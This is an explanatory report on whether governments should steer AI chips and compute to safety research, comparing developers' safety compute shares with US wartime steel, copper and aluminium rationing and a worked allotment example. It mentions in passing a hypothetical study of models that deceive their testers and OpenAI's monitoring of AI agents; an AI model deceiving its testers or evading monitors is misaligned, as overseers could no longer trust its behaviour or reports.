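# Government offices that direct computing and AI supply to safety work

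## Safety work and the computing it gets today

Modern AI systems depend on specialised chips, data centres to house them, and a fairly small number of people who know how to use both. The market mostly decides where these go, and armed forces are among the buyers. Some researchers and policy groups want a government to steer part of the supply towards safety work, meaning the research, testing, monitoring and security intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests that the US government could require AI companies to devote one share of their computing to outside customers and another to safety research. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from a Washington think tank, would have the government act if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold,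 by giving companies reasons to move chips and staff out of that research and into either safety research or wider use of existing AI.

For example, a commerce ministry might be able to influence where 10,000 of next year's chips go. A cloud company wants them for paying customers, a defence ministry for its own models, and a university for drug research. A group of safety researchers asks for 500 to find out why a certain training method makes models deceive their testers. Before answering, the ministry would want to know how much computing safety work already gets and whether more would improve safety. The public record on both points is poor, though better than it was in 2024.

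### Chips, data centres and who holds them

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, a graphics processing unit made by Nvidia. A data centre is a building that supplies thousands of accelerators with power, cooling and fast connections. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). A chip-hour is one accelerator working for one hour, so 100 chips running for ten hours deliver 1,000 chip-hours. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. "Compute" is the common word for processing capacity counted in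 such units.

Compute is one of four inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why governments that want to shape AI often focus on compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects that only a handful of firms can make, and officials can count them and deny some users access to them.

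Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by the estimate of Epoch AI. Owning is not the same as using. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, rent nearly everything they run on, so an order addressed to the owner of the chips would often reach a different firm from the one that decides what the chips do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use by the five leading developers:

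| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside these fleets. Cloud customers rent some of it, and Google and Meta use a good deal to choose advertisements and rank posts. A ministry could therefore redirect chips without taking them from the companies that build frontier models.

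However, it would have trouble finding spare accelerators anywhere. The scarcest component in 2026 is memory. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Samsung has already committed its whole 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation, and expects the shortage to last through 2028, according to *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) from the Russian technology outlet CNews. Samsung says newer generations need larger chips with more layers, so the same factories produce fewer of them. Its rival SK Hynix expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030, when one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, should open, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. A Taiwanese memory executive quoted in Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will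 be so bad* (2026) expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027.

Higher prices have so far added very little supply. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Buyers have responded by reserving future output. Ten large customers hold long-term agreements with Samsung, and such contracts cover 60–70% of its capacity, CNews reports. The ministry therefore faces a market in which private contracts already ration supply. A university or a small testing institute has no such contract, and money alone may not be enough to get one.

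Packaging and power limit the supply of computing, as memory does. A factory has to mount the processor and its memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging that few plants can do in volume. Finished servers then need a site with a grid connection. Berg and Ho cite an earlier estimate that power plants above three gigawatts take around five years to build, although they think government backing could shorten that considerably. Even so, the largest cloud companies were heading for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, lists future overcapacity among the risks of the current rush, so an office set up only to manage the shortage could outlast it.

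### What safety work consumes

Safety work takes in several activities, and their appetites for computing have little in common.

Model testing means giving a finished model many tasks and recording what it does. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, studies what the company's models could do in cyber attacks, in biology and when acting on their own. Testing uses inference, the ordinary running of a model, and its cost depends on how many tasks the testers set and how long the model works on each. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally. They need its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and they run the model repeatedly while recording its internal states. Neither testing nor interpretability research requires building a new model.

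Alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intended, often requires training models. For example, a researcher who suspects that some feature of training causes deception has to change that feature, train the model again and compare the results.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. A second system reads what an AI agent is doing and raises alarms, so the expense grows with the amount of work the agents do. OpenAI's new monitoring of its riskiest internal work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Security, which here mostly means protecting model weights from theft, uses few chip-hours but requires a lot of money for hardened buildings and specialised staff.

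A small calculation shows how far apart these demands lie. The H100's peak rate is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, as given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the peak, the figure Berg and Ho use. One chip-hour therefore yields

1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 2.85 × 10¹⁸ operations.

For the test of a finished model, Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from 2025, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for a national evaluation cluster. Suppose a test occupies 256 chips for two weeks. That comes to 256 × 24 × 14, or about 86,000 chip-hours. For the retraining study, Berg and Ho put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and that of Grok 3, the largest run they knew of in mid-2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶. Dividing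 by the yield of a chip-hour gives the following:

| Job | Chip-hours | Time on a 512-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week test of a finished model on 256 chips | 86,000 | 7 days |
| Retraining a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute | 7,400 | 14 hours |
| Retraining a model of GPT-4's scale, once | 7.4 million | 20 months |
| Retraining a model of Grok 3's scale, once | 140 million | 31 years |

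These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. With 16-bit arithmetic, the training figures would double. A study needs at least one more run for comparison, and some runs fail, but researchers can answer many questions by repeating only the last stages of training, which use the least compute. Developers' own research spending suggests that the single-run figure is too low. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth went into the final training runs of released models and the rest into experiments and other preparatory work.

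The second row matters as much as the last. A retraining study on a small model takes less computing than a thorough test of a large one. The computing needed depends much more on the size of the model being retrained than on whether the work counts as testing or research. An evaluation cluster of the size in the memo would serve testers and many small experiments well, but it would be useless for finding out whether a result holds at the scale of a current model.

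### What safety work receives

The best figure for any developer comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which proposes that AI companies report how they divide their compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own division. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI systems themselves took about 12%.

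The 6% figure for safety work's share of research compute covers one week and relies on best-effort labels, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which Gan also examines, describes the company's compute as one interchangeable pool that it plans as a whole and does not track by individual workload. Gan cites an estimate that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development in 2025, which would put safety work at roughly 3.6% of the total.

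Even so, 3.6% of the fleet is a lot of chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate for December 2025, it comes to about 43,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 30,000 to 62,000 from uncertainty about the fleet's size alone. The fleet had presumably grown by July. A retraining run at GPT-4's scale would take 512 chips 20 months, but 43,000 could complete it in about a week. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a 3.6% share would be roughly $200 million a quarter for safety work.

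No comparable figure seems to exist for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. Epoch AI observes that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, and the broader breakdowns that do exist don't show safety's share. For instance, on Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and half for serving users in 2025. Headcount estimates are also rough. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimates that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred, but the number depends heavily on which job titles one counts.

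Government institutes work on a much smaller scale. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models in the Commerce Department. It had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. If the estimate above is anywhere near right, Anthropic's safety work now spends that much on compute every four or five days. The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), started with £100 million, about $125 million. The memo puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of the British one, but these figures can't confirm that ratio because one is a yearly budget and the other is launch money for an unstated period. Both figures predate the events of 2026, and neither is a count of accelerators or staff. The memo proposes a larger CAISI that would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67–155 million a year to run.

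Nobody appears to publish a total for the computing that universities and nonprofits get for safety work. Some of it comes from public programmes and some from the companies they examine. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, states that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A count of chips would not include these gifts, and the companies can stop providing them when they wish.

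### Whether computing is the shortage

The case for directing chips to safety work rests on the assumption that this work is short of them. There is direct testimony of such a shortage at one developer, OpenAI. In 2023 the company set up a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the compute it had then secured. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that five people familiar with the team supported Leike's account, and one source said that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This evidence is old and comes from a single company in the middle of a leadership crisis, but it is the closest thing to a natural test because the team had staff, model access and ideas and was short only of compute.

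A larger national supply of chips would not have relieved this shortage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet of chips roughly quadrupled in 2024. The team went short because OpenAI preferred to use its compute for other work. An office that wanted to help such a team would have to influence how the company divides its compute, which is much more intrusive than delivering hardware to a laboratory.

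Outside the companies, access to models often seems to limit safety work more than computing does. Testers can judge an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and a developer that does so normally supplies the computing too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that evidence can still be withheld from the public after access is granted. Anthropic gave METR internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR was free to publish its broad conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. By METR's account, much of that evidence was open to more than one reading, so outsiders would have good reason to want to see it, but more computing would not have made it available to them.

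Security also connects model access with compute, because some tests require the full weights, and whoever hosts the weights of a frontier model becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists memo relies on analysts who hold that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could keep out a determined state. It concludes that CAISI would need a sufficiently secure cluster to host such models without an unacceptable risk of theft. A government tester would therefore get limited use from 500 chips in an ordinary commercial data centre, and a hardened facility for them would take a long time to build.

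Researchers who study open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, need no permission. In 2026, the best of these models have trailed closed ones by only about four months, according to the index in Epoch AI's newsletter. But the researchers cannot retrain models as large as these. Compute is probably the binding limit for this group more often than for any other, although this is inferred from the arithmetic above. Direct evidence would be a record of how many safety projects applied for computing time or grants, how many received none, and what the successful applicants produced.

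Another view is that the main constraint is people. Olson's planeload is consistent with that, and so is the staffing plan for a larger CAISI, which would need to hire more than a hundred specialists in competition with the richest employers in the industry. But the workforce may be small because companies have opened few posts, not because candidates are scarce. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that coding and running experiments were both getting faster as AI took over parts of its research. It said compute was also a limit, and might matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. If one safety researcher with a team of AI agents can design and run ten experiments where one was possible before, the same small workforce can use far more computing. Arguments from 2023 that talent was the limit are weaker now for this reason.

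Good ideas are the hardest input to measure. Gan's model at least states the question exactly. It treats safety knowledge as growing at a rate proportional to

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)·√(s/s₀),

where s is the share of compute devoted to safety, s₀ is the present share, and ψ is the part of safety learning that would go on with no dedicated compute, for example from watching how released models behave. Gan sets ψ at one half. Doubling safety compute then speeds up learning by about a fifth. If ψ is nine tenths, a value Gan also tries, the same doubling speeds it up by 4%. The square root builds in diminishing returns, as one would expect if the best experiments come first. Gan offers these numbers as assumptions, and there is no measurement that would decide between them. Anyone who says that safety work needs chips above all is in effect claiming that ψ is low. Leike's complaint points that way,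 and so do the safety agendas that, according to the AI Futures Project, need large amounts of compute either in advance, to do the science, or at runtime, for better monitoring.

Compute is probably the main constraint on large-scale alignment experiments and monitoring, but probably not on outside testing of unreleased models. If a ministry gave its 500 chips to the first safety group that asked, they could easily go to a group whose work is held up by something other than compute.

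### Whether companies would fund enough safety work anyway

Even where more compute would help safety work, a government needs a further reason to provide or direct it. The economic argument is that developers bear only part of the harm they risk causing. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would reduce expected damage by $50 million, of which $5 million would fall on the developer in lawsuits and lost customers. The study is well worth doing, but the developer would expect to lose $5 million by funding it. Competition weakens the incentive further, because rivals can use their chips to get ahead while the developer uses its own for safety. Gan cites economic models dating back a decade on why developers in a race may neglect safety. Developers also have less reason to fund research that will be published, because every competitor can use the findings for free.

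The reply is that unsafe products are bad for business, and that companies already give up a good deal to avoid them. The Next Web reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The 20% surcharge for monitoring comes on top of that. According to Gan, Anthropic stated in its listing documents that it has delayed releases and limited the early availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. The companies have given up more in these ways than any government has spent on the same purpose.

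They do not refute the argument, though. OpenAI rethought its safeguards after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one would expect of a firm that reacts to harm once it has become visible and embarrassing. Commercial motives also affect companies very unevenly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first on risk assessment, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. All five sell AI models in much the same market. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades are not neutral, but it would take a large bias to produce a spread that wide.

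Anthropic's accounts also give some indication of what safety teams compete with for chips. At most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, though the company says demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that Anthropic turns away revenue to keep chips in research, and so values them there above what customers would pay. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which matters a great deal to the company but much less to everyone else. To get more chips, a safety team has to offer the company more value than that research does.

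## How wartime boards rationed scarce materials

A government that wants safety work to have more chips than companies would choose to give it can give some orders priority, or it can decide how many chips each user gets. In the Second World War, the United States first gave priority to certain orders for steel, copper and aluminium. This stopped working once too many orders had priority, and officials switched to allocating fixed quantities. An office that directed accelerators would face the same choice, although accelerators differ from steel in important ways.

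### Priorities and allotments

A priority rating is a mark on an order that obliges the supplier to fill it before orders with a lower rating or none. *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the American war administration, describes how a rated order went to the head of any industrial queue. A rating does not specify a quantity, and in the American system of 1942 it had no end date either, so its holder could use it at any time.

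The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) set out the rules for the system that replaced ratings for the main metals. It defines an allotment as a decision on how much of a material a government agency may receive in a specified period, or on how much of the agency's share each contractor may receive. Before an office can allot a material, it has to account for the whole supply and stop anyone from drawing on it without permission. *Defensive War* calls this wider arrangement allocation.

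Suppose that mills can deliver S tons in a quarter and that customers hold top-rated orders for D tons. If D is smaller than S, every top-rated customer gets everything, and the rest of the market shares what is left. If D is larger than S, then D − S tons of top-rated orders have to wait, and the rating gives the mills no way to choose which. An allotment system avoids this because the office picks shares a₁, a₂, … aₙ for its n claimants under the condition

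a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ S.

Each claimant can then count on its share, as long as the office has estimated S correctly.

Ratings therefore work well when few orders have them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that defence contractors suffered less than other firms in the shortages of 1973 and early 1974 because their orders had ratings. Ratings don't increase supply, so other buyers presumably got less. GAO recommended that Congress consider extending the power to other programmes of vital national interest, such as energy. This may have been sensible, but every such extension raises D.

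### From the War Industries Board to priority inflation

The War Industries Board, the first American attempt to steer industry in wartime, operated from July 1917 to December 1918. It set priorities in production and delivery, arranged price agreements for raw materials and supervised Allied purchasing, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. At first it had no executive power. Its second chairman, Daniel Willard, resigned because he believed the board lacked authority, according to a reference article from EBSCO, and President Woodrow Wilson reorganised it in the spring of 1918. *War Industries Board* (2014), an encyclopaedia article from 1914-1918-online, credits the board with significant progress in 1918 but adds that it often still had to negotiate with industry rather than direct it. The board also could not stop the Army and the Navy from competing with each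 other, according to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history of the Defense Production Act. The war ended before these weaknesses could do much damage.

Bernard Baruch, the board's last chairman, concluded that a war economy needed one powerful bureau to freeze prices and direct resources by priority. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), an economic study of the controls of the Second World War, describes how this idea influenced the next mobilisation. In the summer of 1940 officials began to rate special military orders A, B or C, with ten grades for each letter. The top grade, A-1, soon filled up. In November 1941 they split it into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added AA and AAA above it.

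Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain this "priorities inflation" by the incentives of the people who handed out the ratings. If officials rated every contract A-1, nobody could blame them for late deliveries. Contractors could pass ratings on to their suppliers, and they passed on the highest one they could. Each new top grade then became overused in the same way.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January 1942 and gave all its powers to its chairman, Donald Nelson, a Sears executive. Nelson kept the rating system and let the armed services continue to place their own contracts. Their contractors could extend a rating to any material they judged necessary for the job. Other manufacturers had to apply for ratings, and in June 1942 as many as 130,000 applications a week reached Washington. Meanwhile, the purchasing agencies signed more than $100 billion of contracts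 in six months. This exceeded what the economy had produced in any previous year, so no ranking of orders could have satisfied everyone.

By then, *Defensive War* says, a top rating had become little more than a "hunting license". The Board's Requirements Committee was already dividing raw materials among programmes each quarter, but the people who issued ratings did not keep them within those limits. Merchant ships took steel from the Navy, and synthetic rubber plants took valves from escort vessels. Locomotive factories switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, describes shipyards that held steel they could not install for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels against submarines. Both the shipyards and the escort programme had a good claim to steel, but a rating could not show that one of them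 needed it later.

### The Production Requirements Plan

The Board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which rationed materials factory by factory. Each plant filed a schedule listing its products and their ratings, its orders, its stocks of critical materials and its needs for the coming months. The Board's staff added up the demand for each material and compared it with the expected supply. The Requirements Committee then divided the supply among broad programmes, and the staff cut each plant's schedule to fit and authorised the plant to buy a set amount.

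This had advantages over ratings. The Board could match a plant's supply of one material to its supply of another, so that a plant whose copper it had cut would not receive steel it could no longer use. It could also account for what a plant already had in its warehouse, and the returns showed large excess stocks.

The plan required information that many firms lacked. Many manufacturers did not know how much of their metal went into each rated product, and component makers seldom knew where their goods would end up. A few firms had used the plan voluntarily since December 1941, and in June 1942 Nelson made it compulsory for the metals industries, some 30,000 plants. (*Full Tide of War* instead describes a start in October with about 10,000 larger contractors.) The deadline for the first quarter of 1943 was 25 October 1942. Six days later, 11,500 of the 30,000 plants had still not responded,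 according to *Victory* (1942), the Office of War Information's weekly bulletin. Opponents pointed out that a factory whose form went missing would have to close even if it made a vital part for a bombsight.

Historians disagree about how far the design was to blame. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite the account of David Novick, Melvin Anshen and W. C. Truppner, who thought that the Board had given the plan too few staff and too little time, and that some of the Board's own people had worked against it. The Army also opposed the plan, perhaps partly because it would have replaced the military's own system of ratings. Time magazine concluded in 1942 that red tape had strangled it. These explanations could all be true, but it is hard to see how any staff could have kept accurate quarterly accounts for 30,000 plants with the office technology of 1942.

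### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the Army and Navy's joint munitions board. Eberstadt met with several rival groups, along with British advisers who knew their country's steel allocation system, and worked out a compromise. The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942. It took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July.

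The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon needed at least one of them, so Eberstadt expected that controlling these three would also limit demand for other materials and for labour.

1. Each prime contractor, meaning a firm that dealt directly with the government, drew up a bill of materials for its product. This listed the weight of each metal in one finished unit, including what would become scrap, and the lead time, which is the number of months between delivery of the metal and completion of the product. Subcontractors supplied the figures for their parts.

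2. Claimant agencies turned these bills into requirements. At the start there were seven: the War Department, the Navy Department, the Maritime Commission, a unit for aircraft, the Lend-Lease office that supplied the Allies, the Board of Economic Warfare and the Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

3. The Requirements Committee, on which every claimant had a representative, compared the requirements with the supply that the Board's metals branches expected. Its chairman made the decision after hearing the claimants. An agency that disliked the result could appeal to Nelson.

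4. Each agency received an allotment of each metal for the quarter and had to cut its own programmes to fit. It could hand out up to 105% of its monthly allotment, which the Board hoped would push the mills to produce more. It could also make promises for later quarters, at 80% of the current allotment for the next one, 60% for the one after and 40% beyond that.

5. The agency divided its allotment among its prime contractors and gave each an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket. The contractors passed the number down to subcontractors along with their orders. Makers of civilian goods and of general-purpose parts, such as generators and hardware, got their allotments from the Board's industry branches instead.

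6. Mills filled orders that carried a number. The Board told most of them each month what quantities and shapes to produce. A mill with more orders than it could fill had to refuse the excess and notify the Board, which helped the customer to find another supplier.

7. Mills reported their shipments, so that the Board could check that no agency had overdrawn its account. Firms with large stocks had to report them within 15 days of the end of each quarter. Cheating was a crime, with a fine of $10,000, a year in prison or both.

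The arithmetic behind the requirements is simple. If qₖ(t) is the number of units of product k due in month t, wₖ the weight of steel in each and Lₖ the lead time in months, then the steel needed in month t is

R(t) = Σₖ wₖ · qₖ(t + Lₖ).

In a hypothetical case, 500 tanks due in October, each needing 30 tons of steel four months ahead, would add 15,000 tons to the requirement for June. Priority ratings did not show how much material was needed or when. With this information, the committee could see that a ship due in 18 months did not need its steel yet.

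But reliable figures were hard to get. A January 1943 article from the U.S. Naval Institute compared four ways of estimating requirements and concluded that nobody had yet found one that supplied the necessary facts.

Under the plan, the Board set a dozen or so shares for each metal and left the thousands of smaller decisions to the agencies and contractors, who knew their own products. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this a retreat from detailed planning, which seems fair. The plan also gave the armed services control over most of the metal once the Board had released it.

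Ratings remained in use for everything outside the three metals, but within the plan they no longer affected the delivery of metal. Once the committee had approved a set of programmes, they all had "equal validity", a phrase that Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* quotes from Novick, Anshen and Truppner. The most urgent projects used every tool available. *General Priorities Program*, from the internal history of the atomic bomb project, lists them as priority ratings, production schedules, metal allotments and overriding directives, which ordered the delivery of a particular item regardless of all other rules.

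The change gave small claimants a definite quantity instead of whatever the rated orders left over, though that quantity could be very small. Leon Henderson, who directed the Office of Civilian Supply, expected refrigerators, cars, housing and similar goods to get 1.5% of the steel and less than 1% of the copper. A seat on the committee did not guarantee a fair hearing either. According to *Defensive War*, in early 1942 the committee sometimes sacrificed equally good claims for railways, mining machinery and workers' housing to immediate military demands.

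### What the plan achieved

The results for the last quarter of 1943, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff take from the Board's own reports, show the system in full operation:

| Metal | Expected supply | Claimants asked for | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.41 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
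| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper-based alloys (million pounds) | 1,819 | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

Claimant agencies asked for 27% more carbon steel than the Board expected to have. They had good reason to exaggerate, since they knew a cut was coming. The Board gave them about 85% of what they asked for, which was still 9% more than the supply. The gap closed without further action by the Board, because the agencies passed on only 95% of their carbon steel and the contractors seem to have ordered less than they were allowed to. For copper and aluminium, the agencies passed on less than the supply.

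Some agencies had overstated their needs or since reduced them. Others kept a reserve or found metal elsewhere. The office that managed aircraft production seems to have kept what Novick, Anshen and Truppner called a double set of books. It overstated its need for certain aluminium shapes, received less than it had asked for, and did not cut its aircraft programme to match. It took two quarters for its stated needs and actual production to match. The accounts could stop an agency from drawing more than its allotment, but they were much less effective at detecting inflated requests.

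For decades historians credited the plan for the American production record. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and pointed out that munitions output had roughly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures instead. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Copper production had peaked in June, and aluminium production peaked in October. In statistical tests, they found a clear acceleration in output after the attack on Pearl Harbor but no general acceleration when the plan came in. They attribute most of the delay before 1943 to the time it takes to build factories, and much of the later movement of firms and workers into war production to high profits. Aluminium output, for instance, tripled between 1941 and 1943 after the government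 offered firms profitable terms to build new plants.

Their evidence is strong against the claim that the plan won the war, but less informative about whether the plan divided the metal well. They use broad output series, such as ships, guns and aircraft, so a claimant with 1% of the steel could have gained or lost everything without visibly changing them. The historian Alan Milward thought that without the plan there would have been too little steel for landing craft, an effect that could easily be missed in an index of all ships. Still, if many ration tickets went unused, metal cannot have been very short by late 1943, so the plan's success that year is weak evidence of how it would have coped with the shortages of mid-1942.

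The plan also did not directly allocate parts. A shipbuilder could have all the steel for a quarter's ships but too few valves or motors to finish them. Manufacturers still filled orders for these parts by priority rating, and when they had more top-rated orders than they could fill, they had to take them by date. The Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while an urgent Army order waited. In February 1943, the Board issued an order that let it approve, move and freeze production schedules for the scarcest components. In June it added a scheme that traced each part to the finished product it was meant for. It simplified that scheme in February 1944 because the paperwork had become unworkable.

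The Board grew to about 20,000 staff, and Gropman notes that the plan required many thousands of people and much time. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the plan dealt almost entirely with recruitment. The need to recruit may explain why the plan took eight months to go from announcement to full operation.

### The Korean War and the laboratories

When the Korean War began in 1950, American officials hoped to do without such a system. In *Red gold*, a study of copper in that mobilisation, Dorn (2024) finds that looser controls quickly proved inadequate and all but forced planners to adopt a new Controlled Materials Plan. The plan started on 1 July 1951 under the Commerce Department's National Production Authority. It covered the same three metals, but this time applied only to defence production. Time reported that year that civilian manufacturers would have to scramble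 for what was left.

This arrangement suited research laboratories poorly because they needed small amounts of metal for work that nobody could plan a year ahead. They had depended on emergency help from the agency for much of that metal, and the applications took so long that many projects fell behind. Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951) reports that from July 1951 a laboratory could certify its own need, up to a quarterly limit of five tons of carbon steel, half a ton of alloy steel, 300 pounds of stainless steel and 500 pounds each of copper and aluminium. A laboratory that needed more had to apply for a special quota.

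This is probably the most useful precedent in this history for a small safety group. The agency accepted some risk of waste, limited by a cap, so that neither it nor the laboratories needed a hearing for every few hundred pounds of copper.

### A worked example with accelerators

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country receives 100,000 accelerators a quarter. A defence ministry, other government bodies and cloud companies with government contracts hold rated orders for 130,000, and safety researchers ask for 8,000.

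Under ratings, what the safety order gets depends on its rating. Without a rating, it gets no chips, and neither does any ordinary commercial customer. With the same rating as the others, it joins a queue of 138,000 chips, which suppliers fill in order of date. It gets all 8,000 if it arrives early and none that quarter if it comes after the first 100,000. A research group that has to raise the money before it can order would often be late. If the same demand returns every quarter, the backlog grows by 38,000 each time and reaches 152,000 after a year, when a new order would wait about four and a half months for its first chip.

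Officials could give the safety order a new rating, higher than any other order's. It would then get its 8,000 chips at once, but the defence ministry would ask for the new rating too. The wartime grades AA and AAA arose in much the same way.

Under allotments, an office looks at the whole 138,000 together. The simplest method is to cut every request by the same proportion, to 72.5%. A better one is to examine what each claimant can use. Suppose the office finds that the defence ministry has electricity for only 55,000 new chips this quarter:

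| Claimant | Asked for | After an equal cut | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | 80,000 | 58,000 | 55,000 |
| Other government bodies | 20,000 | 14,500 | 15,000 |
| Cloud companies | 30,000 | 21,700 | 23,000 |
| Safety work | 8,000 | 5,800 | 7,000 |
| Total | 138,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The equal cut rewards exaggeration, even though it looks fair. If the three larger claimants had each asked for 50% more, safety work would have been left with about 3,900 chips. The office therefore needs staff who can question requests, and something like a bill of materials to check them against. For a safety project, this might list the models the team will test or retrain, the chip-hours each job needs, and when the team will be ready to start.

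An allotment is only a right to buy. At a hypothetical price of $40,000 per chip, 7,000 accelerators would cost $280 million. CAISI's entire 2025 budget of $10 million would have bought 250. During the war, claimants had almost unlimited appropriations and the government controlled prices, so metal was harder to get than the money to buy it. Safety groups would need a budget as well as an allotment, or their chips would go back to the pool unused.

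The office could easily apply the 1951 laboratory rule to accelerators. If 50 recognised groups could each certify a need for up to 64 accelerators a quarter, they would take at most 3,200, or about 3% of the supply, and the office could save its hearings for larger requests.

### How far accelerators resemble steel

Steel that went into a ship stayed there, whereas an accelerator can work for years and switch tasks from one hour to the next. If chips last five years, an allotment of 7,000 a quarter builds up to 140,000 in service, and a badly chosen claimant keeps its hardware long after the office has noticed the mistake. New deliveries are also only part of the supply. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about six million H100-equivalents already in use by the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and a plan that covered only new chips would not reallocate any of them.

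An office could allot hours on existing machines instead. The 7,000 chips in the example, running day and night for a quarter, provide about 15 million chip-hours. If each chip matched an H100, that would be enough to retrain a model of GPT-4's scale about once with 16-bit arithmetic, or twice with faster 8-bit arithmetic. Allotting hours suits research better than delivering chips each quarter, because a safety team would not have to buy hardware or find a building, and the capacity would return to other users when the study ended.

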